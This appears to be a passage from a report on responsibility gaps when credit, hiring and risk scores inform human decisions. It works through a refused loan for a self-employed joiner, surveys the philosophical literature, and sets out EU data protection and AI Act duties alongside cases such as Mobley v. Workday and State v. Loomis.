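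Suppose that refusing the joiner's loan was a mistake. The argument for a gap is then:

1. People are responsible for a wrong decision only if they had control over it and knew the facts that made it wrong.
2. The clerk had formal control, since he could have approved the loan, but he couldn't see why the field was red.
3. The bureau's analysts know how the model works, but they know nothing about the joiner's circumstances and didn't decide on her loan.
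4. Nobody else had both control and knowledge.
5. So nobody is responsible for the refusal.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so anyone who rejects it has to find a false one.

### Lifts, candles and loan clerks

The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts with ordinary machines. The operator learns from the manual how a machine will behave, and this knowledge gives her control over it. If she burns her house down while using a candle normally, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This division of responsibility breaks down for machines that keep learning after they are sold. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift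 had changed its own settings since it was installed.

A credit score is usually more predictable than that. Until the bureau updates its model, the analysts can work out the score that any set of data will produce. Their excuse, if they have one, is that they knew too little about the joiner's case to tell that the score was misleading.

The bank also has a clerk, and Matthias discusses a similar arrangement only in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer. He mentions the "trivial solution" of having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He rejects this because the software is meant for places that have no such expert, and adds that nobody would need the machine if every machine could have an expert to control it.

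Banks and employment offices now use both. But Matthias's solution works only if the expert can verify the result. A pathologist can do this by looking at the cells under a microscope, but the clerk can't check what made the field red. If there is a gap in the joiner's case, it is because the bank relies on a person to make a check they can't carry out.

### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that "responsibility" covers several things, and that each can be missing while the others are present. The examples in the last column apply their distinctions to banks and employment offices.

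| Kind of responsibility | What it means | How it could be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong because of what one intended, knew or controlled | Nobody could have foreseen or prevented the joiner's refusal |
| Moral accountability | Having to explain one's reasons and actions to others | The clerk can't tell the joiner why the field was red |
| Public accountability | Having to explain official conduct to a public forum | An employment service can't explain a score to a court because a contractor keeps the model secret |
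| Active responsibility | Having to pursue shared goals and prevent harm | No analyst thinks it is their job to ask how the score treats self-employed people |

The five-step argument is about culpability, so even if it fails, the other gaps can remain. If a careless programmer caused the refusal, somebody deserves blame, but the clerk still can't explain the refusal to the joiner.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that large bureaucracies can produce a gap without machines that learn. They draw on research by Zouridis and colleagues, who found that digital systems move discretion from officials who meet the public to programmers and data analysts, whose work gets less scrutiny. In the Austrian system, for example, whoever chose the scale for education decided how much the warehouse worker's years at college counted, a judgment a counsellor would otherwise have made.

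### What the bank controlled

The bank had both control and knowledge, contrary to the premise that nobody else did. It bought the score, accepted the bureau's cut-off and hid the percentage from the clerk. It also gave him fifteen minutes and asked for written reasons only when he wanted to lend. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026), an opinion article about hiring software, argues that software can't bear responsibility, so responsibility stays with those who designed, configured, bought and benefited from the tool. *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (Clyde, 2021) argues that companies give reviewers responsibility without power, and that the executives and technologists who design the review should be accountable instead.

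The bank can be responsible for what its fifteen-minute limit does to applicants it has never heard of. One could object that its managers knew no more about the joiner than the analysts did, since they knew only that their policy would turn away some people who would have repaid. Matthias thinks such statistical knowledge doesn't help in deciding who is responsible for a particular failure. But people are often responsible for harm when they could foresee only what kind of harm it would be. A haulage firm that makes its drivers work sixteen-hour shifts can't know whom they will hit, and nobody would accept that as an excuse.

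It is harder to say what it means to blame a bank. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci quote a description of companies and bureaucracies as having "no soul to blame and no body to kick". The manager who introduced the time limit may have left years ago. These difficulties matter less for accountability in Bovens's sense, because an ombudsman can question the bank as a single organisation. But anyone who thinks that only individuals deserve blame will still have to look for a person to blame.

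### When ignorance is no excuse

A doctor who prescribes penicillin to an allergic patient can't defend herself by saying she never read the chart. The clerk is in the same position if he had time to open the joiner's account history and didn't. If he read all of it and still couldn't tell why the field was red, his ignorance is a much better excuse.

The bureau and the bank can also be at fault for what they don't know. The bureau could test whether its scores are less accurate for self-employed people. Matthias himself says a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning of the dangers, even if it isn't responsible for what a particular lift did.

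Dutch border police use a camera system that flags vehicles matching a risk profile, but an officer decides whether to stop them. For *Objectivity and accountability in migration control using risk assessment tools* (Dekkers, van der Woude and Koulish, 2018), researchers joined 57 patrols and recorded 800 hours of observation. Officers could let a flagged vehicle pass or stop one that the system hadn't flagged, and many felt that its selection criteria were too general. The police had no data on the selection process and its outcomes, so they couldn't check whether an officer who disregarded the system chose better than it did. Dekkers and colleagues note that this makes it harder to hold individual officers accountable. As at the bank, only the organisation could collect such data.

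Some philosophers think people are to blame for their ignorance only if they knowingly neglected to find something out. On that view, a bank manager who never wondered whether the score worked for self-employed people is blameless. Others think the manager is to blame if a reasonable manager would have wondered. The first view leaves gaps in responsibility in every kind of institution, whether or not it uses scores. It also has the odd result that the least curious manager is the hardest to blame. For an organisation that makes thousands of decisions about people, the second view seems more reasonable.

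### Answering without being at fault

The argument also equates responsibility with blame. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) thinks people sometimes have to answer for a harm even though they did nothing wrong. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver called it bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the child's parents. Kiener thinks the driver owes them an account of what happened and of the care he took.

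In general, he thinks people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. Many philosophers would not go this far. David Shoemaker, for example, denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgment.

If Kiener is right, the clerk, the managers and the analysts may all have to answer for refusing the joiner. He calls this an abundance of responsibility. It creates a different problem, because calling everybody to account is impractical and singling out a few is arbitrary and unjust. Kiener thinks it helps if people volunteer to answer for the decision, because others can then hold them to account without treating them unfairly. A bank could apply this by naming in advance a manager who will answer for every refusal in the red band.

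Critics may say that blame is still missing. Kiener replies that a gap exists only if something is both missing and needed. For example, nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but people don't consider this a gap. He sees no need for blame if people answer for what they did and turn out not to have been at fault. If they were at fault, others can still blame them.

This is a good reply about blame, but it does less to explain to the joiner why the bank refused her. Kiener allows the driver a very short answer, such as that he did his best and couldn't prevent the accident. The clerk could say the same, and the joiner would still not know what counted against her. It is also less clear that a bank must guard against mistaken refusals, since it doesn't generally owe anyone a loan. Kiener's condition fits a welfare office better, because the applicant may be entitled to the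 money.

### Doubts about the gap

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, think the debate repeats older disagreements about what responsibility is, especially about the importance of reactions such as resentment. This may explain why the two sides struggle to convince each other. In the joiner's case, there may be nobody who deserves resentment but many people who could owe her an answer, so whether anyone is responsible depends on which of these responsibility means.

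Others accept that responsibility gaps exist but think they are neither new nor very worrying. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by Simpson and Müller that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and people accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept AI failures on similar terms, provided that the risk of failure is as low as technically feasible and the risk to each person is as small as possible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but object that the argument assumes reasonable standards of care can be set for AI as they are for bridges, which is still unclear.

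The comparison with bridges is most convincing if everyone handling the joiner's case was careful and she was simply one of the 86 in 100 similar applicants who would have paid on time. But properly built bridges rarely collapse, whereas most refusals at 14 per cent turn away someone who would have paid. Whoever set the cut-off accepted those refusals in advance. They may have had good reasons, but the joiner can reasonably ask what those were and whether they considered her loss as well as the bank's.

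Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. But he is writing about autonomous machines, and it is harder to accept that nobody is to blame when a clerk has signed the form.

### Many small contributions

The problem of many hands differs from a responsibility gap, in which nobody qualifies as responsible, because several people may qualify but their contributions are hard to separate. Thompson's 1980 account concerned public officials, and Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* attributes part of the difficulty to people and technical systems sharing tasks, which makes it hard to connect one person's action to the harm.

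Suppose two analysts at the bureau each made a questionable choice. One counted any late instalment as a missed payment, and the other gave too much weight to a recent change of address. The cut-off is 10 per cent, and these are the results for the joiner:

| Choices corrected | Predicted risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14% | High risk |
| Late instalments only | 11% | High risk |
| Change of address only | 12% | High risk |
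| Both | 9% | Below the cut-off |

Each analyst can truthfully say that the joiner would have been in the red band anyway. If that were a good excuse, neither would be responsible for a result that their choices produced together. Kiener rejects such excuses. Following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, he denies that each person's responsibility shrinks when more people are involved. Both analysts can be fully responsible for the result, though one may deserve more blame than the other.

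When several people contribute to a decision, there can still be a real gap in culpability. If both of the analysts' choices were reasonable at the time and only the combination was harmful, there might be nobody to blame. The joiner can't tell whether this happened or somebody was careless, because she has only the clerk's name either way. Better records of who chose what would help her if somebody was careless, but would otherwise only confirm that nobody was.

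### Blame that falls on the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame an operator who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the people who designed and managed it.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in an important tank, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Managers had known for weeks about a pipe that kept clogging, but hadn't shut down the reactor to fix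 it. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

Elish argues that the operators received most of the blame although other people had decided what the operators could see and do. She doesn't claim that they made no mistakes. The clerk, who saw only a red field, is in a similar position, though a refused loan will attract less publicity.

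Montgomery thinks organisations can blame either the human or the software, whichever suits them. Derek Mobley is suing Workday, whose software screens job applicants, after applying for more than 100 jobs through the software and being rejected every time. Workday says that employers make the hiring decisions. In 2024 Air Canada instead blamed the software, arguing that a chatbot that had misinformed a passenger was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. A tribunal rejected this argument. These unrelated disputes show that companies use both excuses, but not that any one organisation switches between them.

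A moral crumple zone differs from a responsibility gap because somebody else does deserve the blame. But a gap can make misplaced blame more likely. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention Danaher's warning that people who can't find anyone to blame may look for a scapegoat.

### Four versions of the refusal

Who deserves blame depends on why the decision was wrong. In each of these four versions of the case, the bank should have given the joiner the loan. Whether anyone has to compensate her is a separate, legal question.

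In one version, the bureau's software ignores decimal commas, so it reads an unpaid phone bill of €30,00 as €3,000. With the right amount, her risk would be 8 per cent and the field would be green. The clerk can't see the bill or the mistake, so he isn't to blame for the error, though he should tell the joiner what he saw and pass on her complaint. The programmer is to blame if an ordinary test would have caught the mistake, and so is the bureau if it didn't require one. The bank shares the blame if other clerks had reported strange scores and nobody followed them up.

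If the bureau tested its software carefully and the mistake still got through, there may be nobody to blame. The bureau would still have to answer for the mistake, correct her record and look for other people it affected. This isn't the kind of gap Matthias had in mind either, because he thinks that errors in conventional software are always the programmer's and that programmers can find and fix them.

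Now suppose the software works properly, but the joiner's file contains a signed two-year contract with a housing association. The bureau doesn't collect contracts, so her steady income for the next two years couldn't have affected the score. If the clerk had time to read the file and didn't, he is to blame for missing the contract. If his fifteen minutes weren't enough, most of the blame belongs to whoever set the limit. The bureau can't include every relevant fact in its model, but it should tell the bank what it leaves out, and the bank should tell its clerks.

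The clerk might also read the contract, think hard about it and follow the score because it is usually right. His decision is still wrong, but he may not be at fault, since he can't work out how much the contract should count by comparing the score with his own view. If the bank never told him that the score ignores contracts, the bank is responsible for that. If it did tell him and he made an honest mistake, no one may be to blame, just as when a careful loan officer without a score misjudges an applicant.

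In another version, the clerk reads the contract and is convinced that the joiner will repay. But his manager cuts the bonus of anyone who lends to more than three people a year in the red band, and he has already lent to three, so he refuses her. The clerk knows the case but isn't entirely free to act on what he knows, and the manager, who largely controls the result, has never heard of the joiner. It is hard to believe that neither of them is responsible, because the manager made a rule that punishes clerks for acting on what they know. So responsibility probably doesn't require one person to have both full control and full knowledge of the case.

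The manager is therefore responsible for this refusal and others like it, and so are any superiors who approved the bonus scheme. The clerk is responsible too, because he knowingly refused someone who should have had the loan. How much blame he deserves depends on what he would have lost by lending. Losing a €200 bonus is a weaker excuse than losing his job. He could also have recorded his disagreement or reported the rule. Together, these people bear all the responsibility for the refusal, but if the bank blamed only the clerk because he signed the form, it would be using him as a moral crumple zone.

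Finally, suppose the joiner belongs to an ethnic minority that the clerk distrusts. Her score is 6 per cent and the field is green, but he refuses her and writes that her business plan is unconvincing. The score was sound and he overrode it, so the bureau did nothing wrong. The clerk had control and could read everything in her file. If he is unaware of his prejudice, he may believe his own explanation, but he should still have asked himself why he had accepted similar plans from other applicants. He deserves the blame, so there is no gap in responsibility.

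The bank can still share responsibility if it fails to look for a pattern. Suppose that, among applicants with a green field, the clerk refuses 12 of 40 minority applicants and 8 of 160 others, or 30 per cent against 5 per cent. These figures don't prove prejudice, since the two groups might differ in other ways, but they are a good reason to question him. If the bank has the figures and never looks at them, it is partly responsible for the refusals that follow. The joiner can't see the pattern herself, because she knows only about her own refusal, and the reason the clerk gave for it sounds ordinary.

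## How the law divides duties among operator, organisation and developer

If the clerk refuses the joiner because of her ethnicity, he deserves the blame, but she would normally bring her claim against the bank. The law places few duties on operators personally and many more on the deploying organisation. From December 2027, EU law will add new duties for developers.

### The official who has to decide

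In many countries, administrative law requires public officials, unlike bank clerks, to exercise the discretion a statute gives them. They may follow a policy, but they must be willing to listen to someone with a reason for departing from it, and they may not let somebody else make the decision.

A gravel company won an English case on this point in 1970, *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government*. The local planning authority had refused it permission to dig up good farmland, and the company appealed to the housing minister. He dismissed the appeal and explained in his letter that his policy was to refuse such applications if the agriculture minister objected, as he had in this case. The High Court quashed the decision because the housing minister had in effect let his colleague make it. He could ask for his colleague's opinion and give it weight, but he had to remain free to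 disagree.

A score could play the role that the agriculture minister played in the gravel company's case. If an employment counsellor wrote that she never approves expensive courses for people in group C, a court applying the same rule would probably quash her refusal to approve one. She could honestly agree with the score every time and still comply, because the rule only requires an open mind. The gravel company could prove its case because the deciding minister had put his reason in writing. A form that records only the group and the result would give a court much less evidence.

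The defendant in such a case is the authority, and the usual remedy is to make it decide again, perhaps with the same result. Officials rarely have to pay damages themselves. In England, someone who sues an official for misfeasance in public office must show that the official acted in bad faith, for example by knowingly breaking the law. In Germany, the state normally pays for an official's breach of duty and can recover the money from the official only in cases of intent or gross negligence. A caseworker who trusts a wrong score will seldom have acted in bad faith or with gross negligence.

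The bank clerk's position is simpler because no statute gives him discretion over loans. He owes his duties to the bank under his employment contract, and the bank generally owes nobody a loan, so the joiner can't sue him for giving too little thought to her wrist. Discrimination is the main exception. Under British equality law, for example, an employee who discriminates can be liable alongside the employer, though claimants have good reason to pursue the employer because it has more money.

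Making operators pay damages more often would probably backfire. A clerk who feared a lawsuit would have another reason to follow the score, because following a high-risk score is easier to defend than a personal judgment that turned out badly.

### What data protection law already requires of the bank

The GDPR puts its main duties on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The bureau is a controller when it produces the joiner's score, and the bank is one when it uses the score. Each has to process her data lawfully and fairly, keep it accurate, and be able to show that it does. Since the SCHUFA judgment, the bureau may also need one of the exceptions that permit automated decisions.

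The bank must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses systematic and extensive profiling as a basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. This rule isn't limited to decisions based solely on automated processing, so the bank can't avoid the assessment by having a clerk sign at the end. A bank that took the assessment seriously would ask whether fifteen minutes is enough time to find a mistake. But the bank writes the assessment itself and normally doesn't have to publish it.

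If the bank or the bureau breaks these rules, the joiner can go to court or complain to the data protection authority. The authority can order changes and, for the most serious breaches, impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Which scores count as high-risk

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the data. It calls the developer a "provider" and the organisation using the system a "deployer". Most of its human oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if its intended purpose is one of the uses listed in Annex III. These include scoring people's creditworthiness, assessing eligibility for essential public benefits, selecting job applicants, and assessing the risk posed by people who want to enter a country.

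According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is classified as high-risk, because it can't change what the system is for. A developer therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules by requiring a person to review each score. The AI Act makes human oversight compulsory, whereas under Article 22 of the GDPR, real human involvement takes a decision outside the ban on solely automated ones.

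Article 6 exempts some systems that fall within Annex III but don't materially influence decisions, such as software that turns scanned visa documents into searchable text. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Even if a system does no profiling, a developer could not describe it as merely preparatory under the draft guidelines if it evaluates the particular case. If the Act had applied to the Home Office's visa tool, the argument that it only allocated applications would not have exempted it, because the tool gave each applicant a risk level.

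The draft counts sole traders as natural persons, but gives an example in which a system that scores a small business owner using only business data does not evaluate a natural person. The joiner's score is covered because it draws on her unpaid phone bill and the time she has lived at her address. A bureau that looked only at her invoices and business account could argue that its score wasn't high-risk, although a refusal would hurt her just as much and she would be personally liable for the debt.

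Because classification depends on the intended purpose, the developer can work out its duties before it sells the system. If a customer changes the purpose, those duties can pass to the customer. For example, if the bureau sold a score that predicts who will answer an advertisement and the bank used it to refuse loans, the bank would take on the developer's duties for that system. The bureau would have to give the bank technical documentation and tell it about known limitations, unless the bureau had clearly specified that nobody was to turn the score into a high-risk system.

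None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up the necessary authorities. A separate proposal to change Article 22 of the GDPR is still under negotiation.

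Many existing scoring systems will stay exempt for longer. If the bureau's system is already on the market on 2 December 2027, the duties apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear from the amended text whether retraining a model on newer loans counts as a change of design. If it doesn't, the bureau could keep retraining and selling the old system for years without the duties applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but that deadline covers a benefit claimant's score and not the joiner's.

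The Act's duty on AI literacy already applies, but the European Union has weakened it. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to take steps to help staff learn about it, and needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Choosing an overseer and assessing the effects

From December 2027, Article 26 will require the bank to assign human oversight of a high-risk system to competent people. The clerk knows a lot about loans but has never learned how often the red field is wrong, so his competence to oversee the system is currently doubtful. Training would help with that but would not give him more time. He would still have 32 applicants in an eight-hour day, with fifteen minutes for each.

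Article 27 requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists these organisations as public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. So the bank is covered, but an ordinary private employer that scores job applicants is not, even though a rejected applicant may lose more than a refused borrower.

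The assessment must describe how the bank will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, and the human oversight. It must also explain what the bank will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The bank must send the results to the supervising authority and update the assessment when circumstances change. In the joiner's case, the bank might record that the score is less accurate for self-employed people and that clerks see every applicant in the red band.

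Such an entry would be valuable evidence, since the bank could no longer claim it had never thought of the problem. But Article 27 sets no maximum for the risk, so a bank could describe the problem accurately, submit the form, keep its fifteen-minute limit and still meet the duty to assess. The Digital Omnibus also lets the bank copy or refer to relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment, which saves work but makes it easier to reuse an old answer.

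For banks, the supervising authority under the AI Act is normally the financial supervisor. It can impose fines for many breaches, and equality bodies can obtain documents through it when their work requires them. The joiner can also complain to it, but the Act gives her no right to compensation.

### Designing a score that people can overrule

Under Article 14, the developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged, the system must enable overseers to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The developer can build measures for this into the system, specify measures for the deploying organisation to carry out, or do both.

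If the bureau sold the bank only the words "high risk", a clerk could hardly interpret them correctly. If it also supplied the 14 per cent, the cut-off, error rates for self-employed borrowers and a warning about automation bias, and the bank's programmers reduced all this to a red field, the bureau could reasonably say that it had done its part. Article 14 is addressed to the developer, even though the bank created the problem in this second case.

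*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this division of responsibility, arguing that by focusing on developers, the Act doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. It also argues that the duty to enable awareness will be hard to enforce. An authority can check that a manual contains a warning, but not easily whether a clerk with 32 applicants still remembers it late in the afternoon.

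Awareness may also be the wrong target. Participants in Green and Chen's trials did best when they gave an estimate before they saw the score, and a developer could build that step into the software. Article 14's general requirement of effective oversight leaves room for such a measure but doesn't name one. A developer that wants to spend as little as possible will probably start with the warning.

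### Mobley v. Workday

In the United States, the most closely watched dispute about a developer's liability is Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, filed in a federal court in California in 2023. Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools disadvantage applicants because of race, age and disability. His federal claims are for disparate impact, which means that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not the harm is intended.

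Workday argues that it sells software and that employers make the hiring decisions. The federal statutes cover employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. In January 2024 the court dismissed Mobley's complaint because it did not allege enough facts to show that Workday was an employment agency (Proskauer, *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*). Mobley then argued that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

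In July 2024, the court allowed this theory to go forward. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it a traditional employer's job, rejecting candidates or moving them on to the next stage. The court again rejected the employment agency theory because nothing suggested that Workday recruited candidates. It also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

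"Plausible" is a low standard. Bussing (2026), in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, describes a motion to dismiss as a legal "So what?", in which the defendant argues that the plaintiff would have no claim even if everything in the complaint were true. A judge who denies the motion has not found that any of the allegations are true.

Three more plaintiffs later joined the case, with new claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday asked the court to throw out parts of the expanded complaint, and Judge Rita Lin ruled on 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, go through her order claim by claim:

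| Claim or theory | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination under California law | Proceeds | The plaintiffs allege that Workday designed and ran the screening from its California headquarters |
| One plaintiff's disability claim, under which the tools can use signs such as medical leave as proxies for illness | Proceeds | The court had already allowed her to amend this claim |
| Another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against her as an Asian American | Dismissed | She had never asked permission to add it |
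| Workday is liable as an employer because it screened its own staff with the same procedures | Struck out | The court had not authorised this new theory |

The last two failed on procedure, so the order contains no finding that Workday's tools treat Asian Americans fairly.

The most important part of the order for the division of duties is Lin's rejection of Workday's argument that an agent can be liable under California law only if its customer is. She relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision under which an agent is directly liable for what it does itself on the employer's behalf. If the plaintiffs prove their case, Workday couldn't avoid liability on the ground that the employers had not been held liable.

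Workday calls the claims false. In a statement reported in CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*, the company said that its technology looks only at job qualifications and that its tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else". The court still has to establish what employers let the software do. If recruiters read every application and used the tool's output as one factor, it would be hard to say that they had delegated the rejections, but the agent theory would be much stronger if the software turned people away before a recruiter saw them.

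The agency theory would be harder to use against the joiner's credit bureau, because the bureau sells the same score to any bank that asks and doesn't choose which of a particular bank's applicants go forward. SCHUFA lost in Europe on a broad reading of "decision", and no court had to find that it was the banks' agent.

### Who pays for the loss

Suppose the refusal forces the joiner to rent a van for eight months at €450 a month, which costs her €3,600. The EU's recent work on liability does little to help her recover that money.

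The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The proposal would probably not have helped the joiner, although commentators often treat its withdrawal as a loss for people in her position. Its preamble excluded harm caused by a human decision when the AI had only supplied information or advice that the human took into account. The Commission reasoned that such harm can be traced to a human act, so the AI doesn't make causation harder to prove. The Commission was right about the clerk's signature but overlooked why the joiner would need help. She can't find out why the field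 was red or whether the clerk would have lent to her without it.

The new Product Liability Directive has become law and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't at fault. Claims can cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. They can't cover property used only for work or data used even partly for professional purposes.

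The directive does not cover pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any such injury or damage, such as the joiner's €3,600. According to the preamble, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves trigger liability either. A patient could have a better case if a defective score underestimated her needs, a nurse left her out of an extra-care programme and she had a stroke as a result, because the directive covers that kind of injury.

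The joiner's best route is probably still the GDPR, which entitles people to compensation for financial and other harm caused by a breach of its rules. If the bureau read her €30,00 phone bill as €3,000, she could argue that it had failed to keep her data accurate. If the bureau and the bank were both involved in the same unlawful processing and responsible for the harm, she could claim the full amount from either and leave them to divide it. This rule resolves the problem of many hands, at least for compensation.

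She would still have to show that the breach caused the bank to refuse her the loan. At the invented bank D, the score caused 50 of the 70 refusals in the red band, so she might have a reasonable chance of showing this. At bank C it caused only 5 of 95, and the bank could reply that it would have refused her anyway.

There may also have been no breach. If her data was accurate and the bureau and the bank followed the rules, she would have to bear the cost of the van herself, even though she would have paid on time.

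### The duties in the loan case

The table applies EU law to the joiner's refusal. "Empty" marks a cell where she would find no duty, no evidence or no route.

| Party and type of duty | Duty | Evidence it holds | Route for enforcing the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk: considering her case | Empty: he owes this only to the bank | Empty: the form doesn't record his opinion | Empty for the joiner; the bank can discipline him |
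| Bank: data protection | Use her data lawfully and fairly; assess the risks of profiling | Its instructions, refusals and repayments; its impact assessment | Data protection authority or court, with compensation for a breach |
| Bank: AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Assign competent overseers; assess the impact on fundamental rights | Empty until it carries out the assessment | Complaint to the financial supervisor; compensation: empty |
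| Bureau: data protection | Keep her data accurate; have an exception if its score counts as the decision | Her data, the weights and the 14 per cent | Data protection authority or court, with compensation for a breach |
| Bureau: AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Design the system for human oversight; empty for an older system without significant design changes | Design documents, tests and instructions | Complaint to the supervising authority; compensation: empty |
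| Any of them: a mistaken refusal without a breach | Empty | Empty: nobody observes whether she would have repaid | Empty |

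## Why the affected person finds the decision hard to challenge

The joiner may have a route to a court or an authority, but she also needs something to argue when she gets there. Contestation means challenging whether a decision was correct or lawful. To contest the refusal properly, she needs:

1. to know that the bank used a score;
2. to know the score's value and what went into it;
3. to know how much it counted in the clerk's decision;
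4. a body that can review both the score and the clerk's judgment;
5. a standard for telling whether the refusal was a mistake.

The fifth requirement is easy to overlook. Suppose another bank lends her the €8,000 and she pays every instalment on time. Her record doesn't prove the first bank wrong, because a 14 per cent chance of a missed payment is consistent with her either missing a payment or paying them all. She therefore has to show some other kind of mistake, such as false data, a fault in the model, a cut-off that nobody can justify, or a clerk who ignored relevant facts.

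### Two replies to one complaint

Suppose the joiner finds out about the score and complains to an ombudsman. She argues that the score is unfair because it counts a phone bill she couldn't pay while her wrist was broken. The bank replies that the score was only advice, and that a clerk read her account history, talked to her and made the decision himself. She then argues that the clerk's decision makes no sense, because everything he learned about her favoured the loan. The bank replies that he sensibly relied on an objective score, which is right more often than he is.

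Either reply might satisfy someone who heard it alone, but the two are hard to reconcile. If the score was a minor factor, the bank should be able to name its other reasons for refusing her, and it has none. If the score was the main reason, the bank has to defend using it for someone in her position. An ombudsman who hears both complaints together can make the bank choose between the two replies.

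The joiner is worse off if separate bodies hear her complaints about the bureau and the bank. A data protection authority can question the bureau about the phone bill, but it won't normally reconsider the loan. A banking ombudsman can examine how the bank treated her, but may have no power over the bureau. The authority could accept the bureau's reply that she should complain to the bank, and the ombudsman could accept the bank's reply that she should complain to the bureau.

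The bank's second reply depends heavily on the word "objective". Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that a "façade of technological objectivity" makes it harder for people to get redress. It covers systems that estimate how likely people are to break a law or rule, such as those used to detect benefit fraud, and calls on states to ban them in policing, migration and social security. The link to redress is plausible but hard to measure, because nobody knows how many people give up when told that a computer treated them like everyone else. A score can be objective in the sense that the bureau applies the same weights to every applicant, yet still be wrong more often about self-employed people than about others.

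### Eric Loomis and the COMPAS scores

The best-known challenge to a score comes from Wisconsin, where prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in 2013 in connection with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent.

The report that officials prepared for Loomis's sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a set of risk-assessment tools then sold by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a person's criminal record and their answers to questions on topics such as school grades and how hard it is for them to find a job that pays more than the minimum wage. It rated Loomis's risk of reoffending as high. The judge cited the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of extended supervision.

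Northpointe treated the weights as a trade secret. Loomis could see his answers and his scores, but not how COMPAS calculated the scores from the answers. He asked for a new sentencing hearing. An expert testified for him that the court didn't know which population COMPAS had compared him with. The judge refused and said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered three arguments that the use of the scores had violated Loomis's right to due process:

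| Loomis's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| Trade secrecy stopped him from checking whether the scores were accurate | He could check his answers and the public records behind the scores, and outside studies had tested how accurate the tools were |
| He had a right to an individual sentence, but the scores describe groups | This would be a problem if a score determined the sentence, but the judge had other reasons and was free to disagree with it |
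| COMPAS takes gender into account | Men reoffend more often, so ignoring gender would make the predictions less accurate for both sexes |

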